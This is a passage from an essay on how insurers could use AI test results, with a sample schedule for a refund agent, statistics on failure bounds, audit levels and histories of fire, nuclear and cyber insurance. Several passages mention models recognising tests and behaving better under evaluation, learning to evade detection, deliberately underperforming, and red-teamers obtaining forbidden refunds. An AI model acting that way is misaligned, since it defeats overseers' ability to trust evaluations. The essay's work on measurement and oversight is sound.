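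The attestation should also disclose any sign that the model recognised the test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a lower failure rate in testing than in use. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Testers can look for signs of test recognition in a model's reasoning only if they can see that reasoning. ARC Prize, for example, can't see the reasoning that its Provider Adapter preserves.

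Finally, the company must state what has changed since the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold.

### A sample schedule

All of this can fit on one page attached to an insurance application. Here is what the maker of the refund agent might submit (the details are invented).

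| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent 4.2, running on a named provider's model, version of 1 August 2026, with the same harness as the live service |
| Tools and powers | Reads orders and uploaded files; issues refunds up to $500; a person approves larger ones |
| Safeguards during the test | Input filter and $500 cap on, as in the live service |
| Test set | 3,000 customer requests, sampled at random from July and August; the developers had not seen them |
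| Runs | One per request. The company also ran the full set on version 4.1, which failed 21 times |
| Scoring rule | The agent fails if it promises or issues a refund that the shop's policy forbids. Unfinished conversations also count as failures |
| Result | 9 failures in 3,000, or 0.30 per cent (95 per cent interval: 0.14 to 0.57 per cent) |
| Red teaming | Two testers, 40 hours in total. They obtained three forbidden refunds, the largest for $480. No attempt above $500 succeeded |
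| Tester and access | An outside firm, paid by the company, with access to the live configuration, a copy without the filter, and all logs. The company could correct errors and remove secrets but not alter conclusions |
| Signs of test recognition | In 12 conversations the agent's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. It failed in none of them |
| Changes since | The provider updated the model on 21 September. The company repeated 500 of the tests, with one failure |
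| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the company changes the model, adds a power or turns off a safeguard |

An underwriter could use this page to question the repeat test after the model update. One failure in 500 is compatible with a true rate of almost 1 per cent, three times the rate in the main test. The underwriter might ask for the full 3,000 to be repeated before relying on the old figure.

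The interval also affects the price. At its upper end, the agent would make 5,700 mistakes a year instead of 3,000, and a cautious underwriter who used that figure in the insurer's pricing formula would charge nearly twice as much. If the company ran four times as many tests and found the same rate, the interval would shrink to between 0.21 and 0.42 per cent. The cautious underwriter would then charge less, which gives the company a reason to test more.

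The entry on version 4.1, which nobody uses any more, shows the underwriter that the company tested twice and did not report only the better result. The company also needs to explain the fall from 21 failures to nine. The developers may have fixed a real fault, or they may have studied the failed requests and taught the agent the answers. If they taught it the answers, the company needs a fresh test set, because the 3,000 requests are no longer new to the developers.

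### Stating a practice and stating a result

Many companies would rather write "we test for forbidden refunds" than "the agent granted forbidden refunds in nine of 3,000 tests". The first statement would be true even if the agent failed every test. A company could also truthfully say that it red-teams its agent even if it only did so for one afternoon two years ago.

Insurers still need statements about how a company tests and releases its models, because a test result covers one version on one date while the policy runs for a year. The most informative statements tie testing to a decision, such as "we do not release a version that fails more than 0.5 per cent of these tests". An auditor can check that promise against the release records. A company that discloses only a score has an incentive to pick an easy test, whereas a release rule commits it to acting on bad results. But a company could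 set the permitted failure rate so high that every version passes, so the insurer needs to see the scores as well as the rule.

### Matching the test to the question

An insurer needs to know which part of the expected loss a test helps to estimate. Trout and colleagues distinguish four kinds of technical test on roughly this basis.

Benchmarks can help an underwriter decide which applications need a closer look, but an insurer could not use an ARC-AGI-3 score to work out how often an agent will misread a returns policy. ARC Prize itself stresses that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world.

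A high score can also mean more risk. Being better at finding flaws in software makes a model more useful to a security firm, but also more dangerous if a criminal gains control of it. The schedule should therefore state whether a test measures reliability, where a higher score is safer, or a capability that could do harm.

An insurer needs a performance evaluation, which tests the specific system on the work it will do, to estimate how often losses will occur. Trout and colleagues suggest measuring how often the system invents facts, whether it leaks copyrighted material, how reliably it uses its tools and whether its performance drifts over long conversations. Red teaming is better for estimating how large those losses will be. In the sample schedule, the testers got three forbidden refunds but never exceeded the $500 cap. That result is more useful than the 0.30 per cent failure rate for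 estimating the largest likely loss from one refund.

Fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, means deliberately breaking one part of a system to see how the rest responds. Engineers at Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the method for ordinary software. In a system of several AI agents, a tester might make one agent produce invented data or faulty commands, then watch whether the others correct the error, stop and raise an alarm, or pass it on. Suppose the refund agent relies on a second agent to check whether a parcel has been returned. A tester could make the second agent confirm every return, including ones that never happened, and see how much money the refund agent pays out before anyone notices.

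An insurer can use the answer to estimate how quickly a small fault grows into a large claim. It could charge a company less if its system stops after ten suspicious refunds than if it carries on all weekend. But the test covers only one customer's system, so it reveals little about accumulation risk.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a company reports that its refund agent passed all 300 tests, and that the tests were independent of one another and together representative of the agent's real work. If the agent's true failure rate were 1 per cent, it would pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Any higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1 per cent.

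That bound is weak for a busy agent. A failure rate of 1 per cent in a million conversations means 10,000 failures.

Dividing three by the number of tests run without a failure gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate. To support a bound of one in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 tests without a failure, or about 474,000 if one test fails. Software can run and mark that many short conversations, but nobody can run that many of the day-long programming tasks that METR uses, or have people review every answer carefully.

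The same arithmetic applies to a reported failure rate of 0 per cent, such as OpenAI's figure for Astra. Zero failures in 30 runs would be consistent with a true rate as high as nearly 10 per cent, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1 per cent. Both results would be reported as 0 per cent, so the company has to disclose the number of runs.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester asks 30 questions ten times each, and the agent gives much the same answer each time a question is repeated, the 300 runs provide little more information than 30 would, and the bound is close to 10 per cent.

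A test set that leaves out part of the agent's work can miss failures, however many tests it contains. Suppose customers upload a file in 5 per cent of conversations, the agent mishandles one in five of those files, and the test set contains no uploads. The agent could pass 300,000 tests and still fail in 1 per cent of real conversations.

A company can also produce a clean result by repeating the test and reporting only the best batch. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, each batch of 300 tests has about a 4.9 per cent chance of containing no failures. A company that ran 20 batches would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch, and it could attach that one to its application without making a false statement. An insurer can prevent this by requiring the company to list every run of the test, or by having the auditor choose the questions and keep them secret until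 the day of the test.

No practical number of tests will rule out every rare and expensive failure. An insurer can instead ask for limits on what a failure may cost. The $500 cap on refunds is one such limit, but 10,000 refunds of $500 would still cost $5 million, so the insurer might also want a daily limit on total refunds.

### How far an auditor can vouch for a result

All these disclosures come from a company that wants cheaper insurance, and somebody has to check them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Each level describes how much an auditor examines and how confident a reader can be in the conclusions. (Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, including METR, so they stand to gain from more demand for audits.)

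| Level | Time and access | Problems auditors can detect | Problems they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; access to several model versions from outside, and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
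| 2: moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, records and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
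| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that these costs are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think auditors can carry out level 1 audits today, but levels 3 and 4 still need technical research. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was close to what they describe for level 1.

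The difference between levels 1 and 2 matters most for an attestation. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself, so the report may partly repeat the attestation it is meant to check. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for selective reporting and models that deliberately underperform, and verifies that the model under test is the one customers use. Most entries in the sample schedule need level 2 checking.

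Few insurance buyers could pay for a $300,000 audit. With a 25 per cent discount, the premium saving would cover it only if the undiscounted premium were at least $1.2 million. The refund company's premium is $200,000. However, the company could rely on an audit that its model provider had commissioned and pay only for tests of the harness, tools and safeguards it had added. One audit of a widely used model could serve thousands of insurance applications if the provider let customers and their insurers see the results.

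The auditor's independence matters as much as its access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, and want standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. At level 3, they would not let the audited company pay the auditor.

An insurer could pay for the audit or do the testing itself, but Insurance Thought Leadership, a trade publication, objects that evaluation data are not independent when the insurer is the evaluator. That is true, though a firm that will pay the claims has good reason not to rate the applicant too favorably. This incentive is weaker for a managing general agent, because another company pays most or all of the claims. An insurer may also have tested only for the losses it covers.

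### From test results to insured losses

Miranda Bogen and Tina Park argued in 2025 for AI insurance as a form of governance, and for underwriting that draws on evaluation data. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026) summarises their argument. Dawson and Wahl write for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and uses evaluations to underwrite it. Actuaries estimate how likely and how costly losses are, and must rely on assumptions and substitute data where they have little claims history. Lawyers settle what a policy covers while courts and legislatures are still working out the rules for AI. Underwriters then decide whom to insure, at what price and with which controls. Bogen and Park conclude that the requirements for getting and keeping cover will shape the field of AI. They also recognise that the largest developers may be able to insure themselves and so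 escape this pressure.

The argument depends on evaluations being a good substitute for claims history. According to an article in Insurance Thought Leadership, an underwriter would need an observable test result that rises and falls with the frequency of losses, a way to estimate the likely size of losses from that result, and a model of how losses add up across many policyholders. The article reports no known public demonstration of all three. A measured hallucination rate, or how often a system invents facts, varies with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business using the system.

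An insurer could keep every policyholder's schedule and later compare it with their claims. If companies with twice the failure rate had twice the claims, the insurer would have good grounds for its discounts. But it might need several years of claims, and by then its customers would have replaced the models that produced them. Kenneally's *Artificial Insurance* examined 15 categories of AI risk and found gaps in coverage, controls and measurement, which it attributes partly to the speed of AI development. An insurer may therefore do better to look for tests that keep predicting claims from one model to the next, even if they are cruder than the latest benchmark.

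Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that leads companies to reduce them. Trout quotes them in his post for the Institute for Law & AI and replies that insurers have considerable room to reduce harm. He agrees, though, that many things would have to go right first.

Even a perfect predictor of claims would measure only part of the harm AI does. An insurer has no financial reason to measure losses that its policies exclude or that exceed their limits. Trout and colleagues think the most extreme risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, need purpose-built institutions and government support. Some everyday harms also don't lead to claims, because the victims can't prove who caused them or have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Courts and legislatures can change this by giving victims new ways to sue.

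If the refund agent grants a refund that a shop's policy forbids, the shop loses money and may sue the agent's maker, so the insurer wants to count such errors. A customer who is wrongly refused a $30 refund will probably complain and give up. Ten thousand such refusals would cost customers $300,000 and might never produce a claim. The scoring rule in the sample schedule does not count them as failures, so a company could improve its score and lower its premium by making the agent refuse more often, while its customers lost more money.

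## Fire, electricity and nuclear power: insurers that set safety standards

Fire insurers in the 1890s had little claims history for electric lighting. William Merrill, an engineer who inspected wiring for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, proposed testing electrical equipment before manufacturers sold it. The board, an association of insurers, turned him down, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories.

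Merrill got another chance in Chicago, which was preparing for the World's Columbian Exposition of 1893. Builders had run miles of untried wiring through halls of plaster and jute, a flammable fibre. Insurers remembered the great Chicago fire of 1871, and in 1892 they considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds. The threat led the director of works, Daniel Burnham, to strengthen the fire service and the water supply and to accept stricter inspections. Two insurers' associations then brought in Merrill to examine the wiring and exhibits. The insurers agreed to cover the fair, at least partly because of his work.

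The fair had no major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. (Twelve firemen died in a fire in the cold storage building, where an investigation found a badly designed smokestack.) Merrill then set up the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau above a fire patrol station, with $350 of equipment and backing from insurers and some electrical manufacturers. He ran his first test on 24 March 1894, and the bureau became Underwriters' Laboratories, or UL, in 1901.

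Local associations let competing insurers share the cost of such tests. But Boston's insurers had money at stake too, and their association still refused.

### How a private test became a legal requirement

An insurer that covers a factory can't test every switch in it, but its inspector can look for UL's mark. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers began using the mark as an informal test of whether to cover a risk, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it too. A lamp maker could lose access to shops without the mark, so it had a stronger reason to pay for testing than the maker of the refund agent, which would weigh the cost of an audit mainly against a discount on its own premium.

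In 1895, there were nine different standards for fire sprinklers within 100 miles of Boston. Men from several fire insurers and a pipe manufacturer formed a committee to write a single standard, and the National Fire Protection Association followed in 1896. The association publishes the National Electrical Code, a private document that becomes law wherever a state or city adopts it. The code requires some products to be listed by an approved testing organisation, such as UL. This gave UL's standards legal force without a general law requiring manufacturers to follow them. Insurers no longer fund UL, and manufacturers pay for its tests.

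It is hard to tell how much the early work reduced fires. In 1922 the members of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national body, were dismayed by the country's fire losses despite all the work on fire prevention (UL, 2019). Losses could have been high even if testing worked, because Americans were wiring their homes quickly then and many fires had nothing to do with electricity.

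### Arc-fault circuit interrupters

An ordinary circuit breaker cuts the power when too much current flows, but a damaged cord or loose connection can spark, or arc, at a lower current and start a fire without tripping the breaker. One modern standard addresses this with the arc-fault circuit interrupter, which detects the electrical pattern of an arc and cuts the power.

UL investigated arc-fault circuit interrupter technology in 1995, in a report for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Trout and colleagues date UL's standard for the devices, UL 1699, to late 1996, and the National Electrical Code's requirement to 1999. They cite an estimate by the commission's engineers that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. They also report that residential fires involving electrical failure fell about 27 per cent, from over 63,000 a year in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

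The devices can't account for most of that drop. The 1999 code required them only on circuits serving bedroom outlets in new homes, and builders had until 2002 to comply. If one home in five had them by 2019, and they halved electrical fires in those homes, the national total would have fallen by 10 per cent. That is probably an overestimate, because new homes have new wiring and fewer electrical fires to prevent. The national fire reporting system also changed its categories in 1999, which makes the two counts harder to compare. But the country had more homes in 2019, so the rate per home fell by more than 27 per cent. A better test would compare homes built just before and just after a local code began to require the devices.

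The case also provides little evidence of what insurers can do today, because UL wrote its study for a public agency and a code with legal force created much of the demand for the devices. The insurers' contribution was to help found UL a century earlier.

### How a town's fire score reaches a homeowner's premium

The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule gives insurers a more direct link between measurement and price. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies insurers with data and standard policy forms, uses it to score how well a community can fight fires. The schedule descends from one that the National Board of Fire Underwriters issued in 1915.

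A community can earn up to 105.5 points: 50 for its fire department, 40 for its water supply, 10 for emergency communications and 5.5 for prevention work such as inspections and public education. The criteria draw on standards from the National Fire Protection Association and similar bodies. The score puts the community in one of ten classes, from class 1 (90 points or more) to class 10 (fewer than 10), and insurers use the class when they set premiums. A house far from a hydrant or a fire station may get a worse class than the rest of its town.

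Suppose a hypothetical town scores 58 points, which puts it in class 5. Better hydrants and firefighter training earn it four more points and move it into class 4. If insurers charge 3 per cent less in class 4, a homeowner who pays $1,500 a year saves $45. No homeowner would pay for a new water main to save $45, but 8,000 homeowners together save $360,000 a year, and their council can consider that when it sets its budget. The incentive disappears if insurers charge the same in neighbouring classes, as some do.

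The cost of measuring is also easier to bear, because one survey of a town can inform the premium for every insured building there, whereas the refund company's $80,000 audit informed one company's premium. Insurers can also check the scores against their claims by comparing fire losses in towns of different classes.

The Insurance Services Office also grades how well communities adopt and enforce building codes, using more than 1,200 data points. Trout and colleagues say the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite a National Institute of Building Sciences finding that adopting up-to-date codes brings $11 of benefits for every $1 of cost. That is good evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show how many towns adopted them because of an insurance grade, and some would surely have done so anyway.

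Trout and colleagues want a similar scoring schedule for AI agents. It would rate an agent on its safeguards and monitoring, its stress test results, and the quality of its owner's governance.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers started with almost no claims history. Trout recounts that Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, but utilities largely stayed out of the market while they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry liability cover and directed victims' claims to that cover, whoever had caused the accident. The government promised to pay part of any losses above that cover.

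No single insurer wanted to bear the whole risk of a nuclear accident, so insurers pooled their money through a joint association, American Nuclear Insurers. Because it has a state-permitted monopoly, the association can spread the cost of a bad accident over many future years of premiums, which an insurer with competitors would struggle to do.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with assessments on the industry. Since 2024 the operator's own policy has covered the first $500 million of liability. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total for some 95 reactors. Each operator can therefore lose money through another operator's carelessness, which gives it a reason to care how the others run their plants. But the Act caps the industry's total liability,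 so this incentive does not extend to losses above the cap, and victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and turns their findings into an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. Trout cites J. E. Gudgel's finding that the factor correlates with reports by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. It also correlates with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that usually keeps its ratings private. The factor thus seems to reflect how safe a site is, though the engineers may have relied partly on the regulator's findings.

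Nuclear insurers' engineering reports change a plant's premium by at most about 40 per cent, which is $400,000 a year on a premium of $1 million. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor produces $40,000 worth of electricity an hour, so the largest discount is worth about ten hours of output. An operator has far stronger reasons than this discount to avoid an accident or an order to shut down. If the inspections make plants safer, it is probably because the engineers find faults and press operators to repair them.

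Trout also uses nuclear insurance as evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. In 1981 researchers inferred from premiums that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The Rasmussen Report, a government-commissioned study from 1975, had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

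Over a longer period, the insurers' estimate of the risk looks too high. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without serious core damage, while a rate of one in 400 reactor-years would predict at least ten such accidents. Operators improved safety after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which may explain some of the gap. The premiums may also have included a margin for uncertainty that the researchers read as probability. In either case, the insurers could price cautiously because the law gave their customers little choice but to buy.

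The insurers' conduct is mixed evidence of their confidence. The pool has been profitable and has steadily kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. But its maximum coverage, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

### What made measurement possible

These hazards changed slowly. A lamp that passes a safety test will behave much the same months later, and so will other lamps of the same design. Reactors also stay in service for decades. The electrical code first required arc-fault devices four years after UL studied them, but the delay did little harm because house wiring had barely changed. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would mean about twelve doublings in four years. They accept that standards for agents will have to change far faster than UL's did.

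UL's tests were also repeatable. If a switch overheats at a certain current in one laboratory, another laboratory can check the result by running the same current through another switch of the same model. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, depended heavily on the scoring rule. Nuclear inspectors rely more on judgement, which is practical because they have only a few dozen sites to visit.

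Nuclear power shows that insurers can set safety standards without a long claims history, but nuclear insurers did know which accident they feared. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have identified, even when they're unsure of the odds, and badly with dangers they have not considered. Life insurers had models of pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Property insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and paid heavily for businesses that had to close. Some had believed that their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. A schedule of AI test results can also omit dangers that the insurer has not considered.

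The buyers had few ways to avoid the insurers' demands. The law requires reactor operators to have insurance, and the pool had no rival that could attract them by demanding less. Mortgage lenders usually require home insurance. A company that buys AI insurance voluntarily can look for an insurer that doesn't ask for test results, or go without. This is one reason for proposals to make AI insurance compulsory or to set up a mutual insurer owned by AI developers.

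Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to fire insurers, who bore the cost of its mistakes. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works, despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a product are usually the people it could hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. But much of the risk from advanced AI falls on outsiders, such as a company whose network a rogue model attacks, and the developer's customers have less reason to pay for their protection.

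In theoretical work, Trout similarly finds that insurers can add little to safety where customers already punish dangerous products, and more where a catastrophe would mainly hurt people who aren't customers. Weil's example of insurers protecting outsiders is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. It rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, whose injuries the insurers may have to pay for.

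UL's history doesn't fit Weil's argument perfectly. Some manufacturers backed Merrill's bureau from the start, so UL did not depend on insurers alone. Electrical fires also spread to neighbours, who chose neither the lamp nor the wiring. A buyer's wish for a safe lamp only partly protects those neighbours, and a careless landlord may not share that wish. The electrical code binds that landlord whether or not he has insurance, but it developed only after insurers and engineers had begun testing equipment. Most potential victims of a nuclear accident are outside the plant, and Congress made insurance compulsory while the nuclear industry was still new.

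## Cyber insurance: two decades of security questionnaires

Cyber insurers had a harder job than fire and nuclear insurers, because companies change their software constantly and attackers adapt to each new defence. Cyber cover was also optional for most companies, so an insurer that demanded too much could lose customers. AI insurers face both difficulties, which makes cyber insurance their closest precedent.

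### How a disclosure law created a market

In 2002, thieves stole data on thousands of California state employees from a state data centre. Partly in response, California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information, which covered any breach affecting its residents. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it, and insurers began to sell cover for the lawsuits (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached company spent $1.07 million on lawyers and settlements, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people.

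In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to ask what was holding back the cyber insurance market. The government wanted more companies to buy cyber insurance because it expected insurers to improve their customers' security. Insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and offer discounts for them. They could also update their requirements every year, while a regulator might take years to write a single rule. Advocates of AI insurance now make much the same argument, but with evaluations in place of claims records, which are missing for AI.

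The insurers relied mostly on long questionnaires that asked whether an applicant encrypted its data, updated its software regularly, had a plan for responding to attacks, and used multi-factor authentication (MFA). Schwarcz and Wolff object that a company can encrypt its data badly, or turn on MFA and forget some old accounts. If MFA protects 397 of a company's 400 accounts, its finance director can answer "yes" in good faith, but a thief with the password to one of the other three can still log in. The insurer won't learn about those three accounts from a yes-or-no question.

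### Ransomware and the first firm requirements

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand money to release it. Claims for these attacks rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which surprised insurers and led them to raise premiums steeply. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as a sign of how little insurers had learned about predicting or preventing such attacks.

Trout and colleagues partly blame competition. In a soft market, when cover is cheap and plentiful, an underwriter who insists on a safeguard may lose the customer to one who doesn't. They think that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements, multi-factor authentication could have spread much earlier and reduced the surge.

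Google published good evidence for MFA in 2019. In its research, cited by JD Supra (2022), MFA blocked 99 per cent of bulk phishing attacks on Google accounts and 66 per cent of targeted ones. The figure for targeted attacks is probably the better guide to how well MFA would stop a determined ransomware gang, and a company's network has more ways in than a Google account. Even so, an insurer that read the research in 2019 could have required MFA before the worst of the losses. According to JD Supra, more insurers began to require it after May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut the Colonial Pipeline, the largest US oil pipeline, for several days.

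It isn't clear how much insurers contributed to the spread of multi-factor authentication (MFA). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with making MFA standard after they grew nervous about cyber risks in the 2010s. Trout and colleagues describe a later change that came only after heavy losses. By then, companies had seen a cyberattack shut down a pipeline and had their own reasons to protect their logins.

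Insurers were also slow to share data. In 2021, after the industry had sold cyber cover for more than a decade, several of the largest insurers formed CyberAcuView, which analyses its members' combined records. Trout and colleagues contrast this with anaesthesia. When malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study confidential claims together and publish safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and monitors probably helped, but Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause. Anaesthetists had an easier problem than cyber insurers because they did not face attackers who adapted to their precautions.

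Many cyber insurers now check some of the answers themselves. Trout reports that they continuously scan policyholders' systems for weaknesses, using new software and help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information. He adds that insurers have agreed on requiring a few controls, including MFA and endpoint detection, which is software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, however, says that the market matured over about 20 years without building the infrastructure for verification. Both accounts may be right about different parts of a network. A scan from the internet can find an outdated public-facing server, but it usually can't show whether an administrator inside the building needs MFA to open the backups.

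### Travelers v. International Control Services

An Illinois lawsuit shows what can happen when an insurer relies on a signed answer about MFA. International Control Services, or ICS, makes electronics in the town of Decatur and had 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In March 2022 its president, Dennis Espinoza, signed an application to Travelers for cyber insurance and a separate "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation". By JD Supra's account of the insurer's complaint, the attestation stated that ICS would require MFA for:

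- employees reading email through a website or cloud service
- remote access to the network
- administrators' access to directory services, backups, network equipment, servers and other devices.

Travelers issued a policy that took effect on 4 April. In May, attackers got into an ICS server and infected it with a virus called ZEON. According to Reed Smith (2022), the policy had a $1 million limit and the attack was apparently the second ransomware attack on ICS in two years. Travelers investigated and, according to its complaint, learned that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, which filters traffic between the company's network and the internet, and not on the server the attackers entered.

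Travelers refunded the premium and on 6 July asked a federal court to rescind the policy. It said it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth. H-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), a security newsletter for the health sector, said Travelers appeared to have a strong case.

ICS gave up 51 days later, on 26 August, when the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported from the filing. They agreed that nobody could claim under it for any past, present or future loss. Each side paid its own costs, and the dismissal was with prejudice, which prevents Travelers from bringing the same claim again. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the attestation was false or material. The account of ICS's actual security comes from Travelers' allegations. ICS may have given up because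 they were true, or because a long lawsuit could have cost a large part of the $1 million at stake.

Travelers' question was good because it listed each kind of access, which gave Travelers specific answers to check against the facts. If Travelers had asked only "Do you use MFA?", ICS could have truthfully answered yes, because its firewall had it. An insurer of the refund agent could likewise ask which refunds need a person's approval, instead of asking whether the company has "human oversight".

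But Travelers learned the truth only after the attack. Small premiums help to explain why cyber insurers trust the form and check it only after a loss. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent of the policy limit, which would be $500 to $5,000 a year for a $1 million policy. (ICS may have paid more, since it had been through an attack before.) Paying an engineer to inspect the network for a day or two could use up most of that premium. After an attack, the same inspection could save the insurer as much as $1 million. Waiting protects the insurer, but the customer finds out only after an attack that it has no cover.

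The threat of rescission might still persuade applicants to check their own answers. In *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*, the insurance broker Lockton reports that insurers increasingly cite incorrect application answers when they contest claims. Dark Reading's *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestation of Security Controls* suggested that the suit could change how underwriters treat such answers. But the threat works only on someone who suspects that an answer may be wrong, not on a company president who signs the form believing that MFA covers the whole network.

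An insurer can also pay the claim and then sue whoever failed to provide the safeguard. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) describes a case involving CoWorx, a staffing company hit by ransomware in 2024. Its insurer paid more than $500,000 and then sued data management and cybersecurity suppliers. The insurer alleges that one of them, Congruity 360, never set up MFA although its contract required it. This approach suits AI because the maker of a refund agent may have to rely on its model provider's word that a safety filter is on. If the insurer pays the claim and then sues the provider, the agent's maker keeps its cover and the provider has a reason to keep its promise. However, the insurer could recover little if the contract limits the provider's liability.

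### Why Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to fail

Schwarcz, an insurance law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that AI insurance will do better than cyber insurance. They expect insurers to set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and sector, as most cyber insurers do. Such premiums can keep an insurer solvent, but they wouldn't reward a developer for spending heavily on safety.

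One reason is that insurers had too little data, because companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep many other attacks secret. Attackers also adapted to new defences, so past losses were a poor guide to future ones. The public record of AI failures may be even less representative, because it consists of voluntary reports and failures too visible to hide. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that AI often causes harm by accident, whereas cyber incidents are almost always deliberate, and that accidents should be easier to predict. But they think the pace of AI development will cancel this advantage except in narrow uses with a long record.

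Fear of lawsuits makes the shortage worse. A detailed incident report can help a plaintiff, so an insurer may prefer not to collect one. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about much else, gives the example of cyber insurers that have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, including how the attackers got in. The lawyers did this to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

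Trout and colleagues hope that AI companies will share more, because a hallucination rate doesn't help attackers or reveal anyone's personal details. But if the refund agent's maker knew that its agent failed 0.3 per cent of the time and released it anyway, a plaintiff's lawyer could use that figure in court. Trout thinks the only real remedy is for legislators to require disclosure and clarify who is liable, so that companies gain less by hiding their mistakes.

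Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers can judge how safe an AI system is. A large company's network is too complicated to assess without extensive testing by specialists, and they consider assessing AI at least as difficult. They cite a 2025 Accenture survey in which only 20 per cent of companies were confident that they could secure their generative AI models. In a 2025 IBM study, 13 per cent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls on their AI systems.

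The IBM figure could support the opposite conclusion, that insurers have an obvious safeguard to ask about, because nearly every breached company lacked access controls. But insurers would also need to know how many of the companies that weren't breached lacked them. If that share were also 97 per cent, asking about access controls wouldn't help an insurer predict which companies were likelier to suffer a breach.

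Competition discourages the testing that might settle such questions. Two insurers might bid for a customer whose policy would normally cost $8,000, with one spending $4,000 to test the customer's systems and the other only sending a form. The first has to charge $12,000 unless its tests prevent some claims, so the customer will probably choose the second. A customer that passes the tests could also show the report to the second insurer and ask for a better price. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers in a fast-growing market to avoid spending on tests. The problem is less severe for large policies, because $4,000 of testing adds only 2 per cent to a $200,000 premium.

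Many policyholders depend on the same few software suppliers, so cyber insurers face accumulation risk, the chance that one event causes many claims at once. Insurers have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some disasters, such as attacks by foreign states.

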